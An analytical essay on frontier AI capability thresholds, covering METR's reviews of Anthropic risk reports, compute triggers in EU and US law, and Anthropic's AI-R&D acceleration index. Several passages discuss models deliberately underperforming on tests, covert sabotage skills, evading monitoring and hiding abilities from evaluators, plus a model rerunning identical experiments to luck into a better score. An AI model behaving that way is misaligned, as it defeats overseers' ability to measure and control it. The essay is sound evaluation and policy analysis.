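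OpenAI relied on this argument in 2025, when it wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. The company sets cutoff scores for its automated tests in advance and calls them indicative thresholds. If a model scores below them, a group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it isn't High or Critical.

But OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. The company says it allows for this uncertainty, and the same group can ask for slower, more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or probing by experts.

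Showing that a model lacks a skill requires an upper bound on its ability, which is difficult to get for the best models. METR (2026) tried to find one for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, so the tasks didn't provide an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on all the available evidence, including trends in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task.

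The argument is weakest for a model that knows little about a domain but plans well. Suppose that a project reaches *n* points at which someone needs specialist knowledge. The model already knows what to do at a share *k* of them. Where it doesn't know, it finds out by searching or experimenting with probability *s*. If these chances are independent and every gap is fatal, the chance of finishing is

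$$P = \big(k + (1-k)\,s\big)^n$$

Here are three invented models and a project with 20 such points:

| Model | Already knows (*k*) | Fills a gap (*s*) | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that can't look anything up | 90% | 0% | 12% |
| Ignorant but excellent planner | 25% | 95% | 47% |
| Ignorant and mediocre planner | 25% | 50% | less than 0.01% |

A quiz without search tools would measure only *k*. The expert would score 90% and the other two 25%, so the company would add safeguards to the expert and clear the model most likely to finish. The quiz also can't distinguish the excellent planner from the mediocre one, although the excellent planner is thousands of times as likely to succeed.

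The missing evidence is *s*, which could vary a great deal between domains. Much of what a hacker needs is in documentation, and a failed command wastes almost no time. Virologists learn many things at the bench that nobody writes down, and an experiment can take a week. A company could therefore be right to clear the planner that lacks domain knowledge for laboratory work but wrong to clear it for a project done entirely on computers. To find out, the company would have to give the model search tools and a long task in the domain. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing facts once someone supplied them, which is a reason to run such a test.

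Judging domains separately can also hide mistakes with a common cause. Suppose a company rules out four dangerous skills and has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. If the mistakes are independent, it has a 19% chance of making at least one but almost no chance of making all four. If they would all come from the same fault, such as a poor scaffold or a model that deliberately underperforms, the chance of any mistake is only 5%, but the company would be wrong about all four skills. Four reassuring results from one test set-up are much weaker evidence than they appear. Comparing results across domains might reveal the fault, for example if a model that plans well in ordinary use shows little ability in every safety test.

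### Whether companies explain their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2025 that their evaluation reports usually don't explain why the scores indicate safety, even when the scores look high. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell which score would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any domain. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, didn't think the argument adequately supported that conclusion. Extending the conclusion to every domain requires a good deal of generalisation, because Anthropic's tests of automated research focus on AI research. Anthropic says it focuses on AI research because the field probably suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess than others. Weak results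 in AI research are some evidence of weakness elsewhere, but only if models are strongest at AI research.

Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. In a February note, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In 2024 it had also admitted that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models was low.

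Anthropic now thinks it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so in its current policy it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold instead of relying on scores. Its Risk Reports must include the reasoning behind their conclusions, and outside reviewers are to comment on the quality of the analysis.

This answers the complaint about missing explanations, but it makes the rules less definite. It is clear whether a model has reached a preset score, but people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The policy also doesn't require outside review of every report. Anthropic must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, asks for one, or if a model crosses the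 threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

OpenAI's handling of Astra avoids some of the difficulty. The company acted when it could no longer rule out a Critical level, three and a half weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached one. This approach adds safeguards when there is uncertainty, so a weak argument for safety does less damage. But it works only if someone recognises that the argument is weak. Astra's high hacking scores had made this obvious, whereas it would be easy to miss in a model with low scores and an undetected ability to plan.

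### METR's October 2026 review

The question of generality is hardest to avoid for the misalignment threshold, because sabotage isn't confined to a single domain. While the risk is still merely plausible, Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to rely heavily on the limits of models' capabilities. Accordingly, the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skills for acting without being noticed. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well safeguards would limit the harm.

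Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

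Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Mythos 5 had solved software tasks that no public model had solved before. Anyone who judges that the models' limited capabilities keep the risk low must therefore assume either that sabotage requires something these models are bad at in every domain, or that their covert skills have lagged behind their other skills.

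The argument for inferring low dangerous capability from low general capability is that serious sabotage is a long, open-ended project. METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to prioritise in research. A model with those faults would probably also struggle to plan months of secret interference. This inference depends on the assumption that sabotage is at least as hard as the projects the model fails at. Some sabotage might be much easier. Inserting one subtle flaw into a program takes far less planning than running a research project, and an excellent hacker is well prepared to do it.

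A weakness in covert skills would be easier to reconcile with high hacking scores. On an undefended cyber range, a model can fail a hundred times and carry on, but a saboteur may have to stop after being caught once, so success on cyber ranges is weak evidence that a model can avoid detection. If a model has a 90% chance of going unnoticed at each step, it has an 81% chance of getting through two steps unnoticed and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. A model that is very unlikely to complete a long plot could therefore still be dangerous in a short one.

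Testing covert skills directly would require less guessing about how far other skills carry over. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, examines several such skills, including keeping secrets, reasoning in ways that observers can't read, and acting carefully and decisively. Low scores on these tests would be more relevant than low scores in biology if the model was trying, but that is hard to check because a model good at deception might also be good at hiding that skill from a test.

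The next model may not have whichever weakness METR's judgement relies on. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Two weeks after the misalignment review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. As such models become able to do more open-ended work, an argument from general weakness can support less, and the case for safety has to depend more on alignment and monitoring, which the October reviewers found less convincing.

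## What triggers based on overall capability assume

A model that plans very well but knows little about viruses or hacking could stay below every domain threshold. Some rules act on a measure of the whole model instead. In its simplest form, such a rule is

$$A \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{examine the model in every dangerous domain}$$

where *A* might be the amount of computing that went into training, or a score that combines many benchmarks. The rule assumes that one number tracks danger in every domain well enough to decide when to look closer. The number doesn't have to measure the danger itself. A false alarm costs only some extra testing, so a regulator or developer can afford to set the line low.

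How low the line is set makes a big difference. Suppose that skill in some domain becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above average and has a correlation of 0.7 with *A*. If the line on *A* is also at two standard deviations, a model just below it has a 20% chance of already being dangerous in that domain. If the line is at one standard deviation, the chance is 3%. But if there are four such domains, and a model's deviations from the skill *A* predicts are independent across them, the chance that it is already dangerous in at least one is 13%. A correlation of 0.9 would lower that to 2%.

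### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception.

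The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion comes close to measuring general agentic capability. It covers benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Other criteria cover the model's size, training data and reach. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

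California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures.

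Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by refusing to answer or underperforming on purpose. Compute also correlated closely with knowledge of hazardous biology in Ren and colleagues' study, though their models varied enormously in size. But among the more recent models in Zhu's study, release timing and scale predicted scores on agentic and professional work much less well than other benchmarks did.

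### Two ways to stay below the line

A small specialised model can be dangerous with very little compute. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in training. Take an invented model of DNA with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly an eightieth of the European line and an eight-hundredth of the American ones. Even if it designed viruses better than any human expert, it would be far from triggering any of the three laws.

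Lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't solve this problem, because the laws apply to general models. California, for example, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA may not qualify, however much compute its training used. Covering it would require a rule based on the model's purpose or training data.

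The other way to stay below the line is to improve a model after its main training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. The total is 9 × 10²⁴, still below the European line, although the second stage may have taken the model from mediocre to excellent at hacking. SB 53 expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, and a recital of the EU Act counts fine-tuning before deployment. But an operation can add far more skill at one stage than at another.

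Some improvements, such as a better scaffold or a larger token budget, need no training. Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can take much less compute than the original needed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a distilled copy of a frontier model if the copy's compute cost more than $5 million.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and the threshold would miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to California's definitions every year.

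Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to reassess its models fully after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of improvements made by further training. Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying the amount of computing by how efficiently the developer uses it, so three times the computing at three times the efficiency is a ninefold increase. This solves part of the problem, but efficiency is an estimate that outsiders would find hard to check, unlike a count of raw operations.

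### Anthropic's automated R&D threshold

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold based on capability instead of compute. It covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, where it expects current models to be strongest and easiest to assess. It adds that faster AI research could, by itself, make every other danger in the policy develop very quickly. If models are strongest at AI research, they should reach the threshold there first, and the test gives early warning for the other fields. The warning could come too late if a model were better at designing weapons than at improving AI.

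Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities doubles, automated research is plausibly a major reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

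The second route matters because AI could greatly speed up research before it can replace researchers. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 argument for leaving out this possibility.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in one period. Doubling the rate means fitting two periods' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

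In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI brought it back to the old rate, the threshold wouldn't be met even though AI had doubled what the pace would have been. Anthropic reasons that AI's help may only keep offsetting the slowdown, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster. A threshold designed this way could remain unmet while models did a large share of the research.

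### The index and its slope

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, to measure aggregate capability. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, describes the method. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal scores, so AECI figures aren't comparable with the public index.

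Anthropic then plots its best models' scores against time, leaving out any model that didn't beat its predecessors, and fits one straight line before a chosen break and another after it:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the break}}{\text{points gained per year before the break}}$$

For Mythos Preview, the system card gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break is. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, lists the slopes:

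| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is the least reliable because, with the break at Opus 4.6, the second line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. An error of two points in its score would change a slope over two months by 12 points per year. The error could easily be that large, since most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also found that the size of the bend varied considerably depending on which benchmarks it used.

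Two of the three ratios reached 2, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold. Anthropic had interviewed staff and traced the identifiable gains to human research done without much help from AI, though it couldn't publish the details. The slope also reflected the work of earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress. The company also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution and found them overstated.

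Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the same month, gives another reason not to treat acceleration as proof of automation. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, a change in the kind of model developers build.

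Anthropic therefore uses the slope mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI. It argues in the system card that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This inference holds only if nothing else is slowing progress, as the July example shows.

Anthropic based the decision mostly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than on the index. The model had beaten the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so they were no longer hard enough to be informative. In a survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Its reported weaknesses included managing itself on ambiguous, week-long tasks. In one optimisation project, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a better measurement by chance. These faults would matter in moving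 a company's accounts, and people found them by watching the model work.

Anthropic also considered whether a model could transform AI research through narrow skills alone. It thought this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models. The skills would have to be extreme and repeatedly useful in core areas of the work, and the company expects it would notice them. Anthropic therefore assumes that dramatic acceleration requires broad ability, and an aggregate index is relevant only under that assumption.

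### METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision

By autumn, the evidence for AI-driven acceleration was stronger. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

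The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Unreleased models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

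Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The remaining evidence mostly concerns benchmarks with clear answers, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR was unsure how far the result extends to broader real-world ability. A doubled pace on this index is therefore weak evidence that models are improving at open-ended work twice as fast.

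Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, examines what a doubled pace would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment. A simple version of the argument assumes that half of normal progress comes from more training compute, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from better methods. Finding better methods takes researchers and computing for experiments in equal measure, so making researchers *u* times as fast speeds up this half only by the square root of *u*:

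$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{u}}{2}$$

Doubling the overall pace then requires researchers to work nine times as fast. The fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.5, which fits Anthropic's conclusion in April. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would now take perhaps a tenfold gain, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is less impressive because Anthropic thought in April that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about fortyfold, and because METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

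Cotra concluded on November 6 that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects.

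Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted that it once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. The exact threshold is also hard to apply in retrospect. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's own figures, according to Zinner. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish those two readings. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and the filing doesn't specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

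### Combining overall triggers with domain tests

An aggregate index can easily miss a jump in one domain. Suppose an index averages 100 benchmarks, five of them in biology, and a new model scores 30 points higher than its predecessor on those five and the same on the rest. The index rises by only 1.5 points. Anthropic's index weights benchmarks differently, but a jump in one domain can still barely move an index of hundreds of tests. A domain test would detect the jump immediately, but it would miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for or one that came from a combination of skills.

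The laws already combine the two approaches to some extent. In Europe, the compute line helps decide which models need attention, and the code of practice then has signatories assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is dangerous in only one domain gets the safeguards for that domain. But a model that is never picked out for attention, such as the DNA model, misses these assessments, so domain tests also need their own triggers.

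Using two triggers together helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each misses 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. An aggregate index and a hacking test both depend on benchmark scores, so a poor scaffold or a model that hides its abilities could make both results too low. Training compute doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, so it is useful alongside domain tests even though it is a cruder measure than the index.

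A gap between a model's overall score and its score in one domain can itself be a trigger. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average overall but only average in biology. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, only about one such model in 40 would do that badly in biology by chance. The developer may have filtered virology out of the training data, or the model may have refused questions, lacked the right tools or held back. Testers could check the transcripts for refusals, then repeat the test with search tools to see how much the gap narrows.
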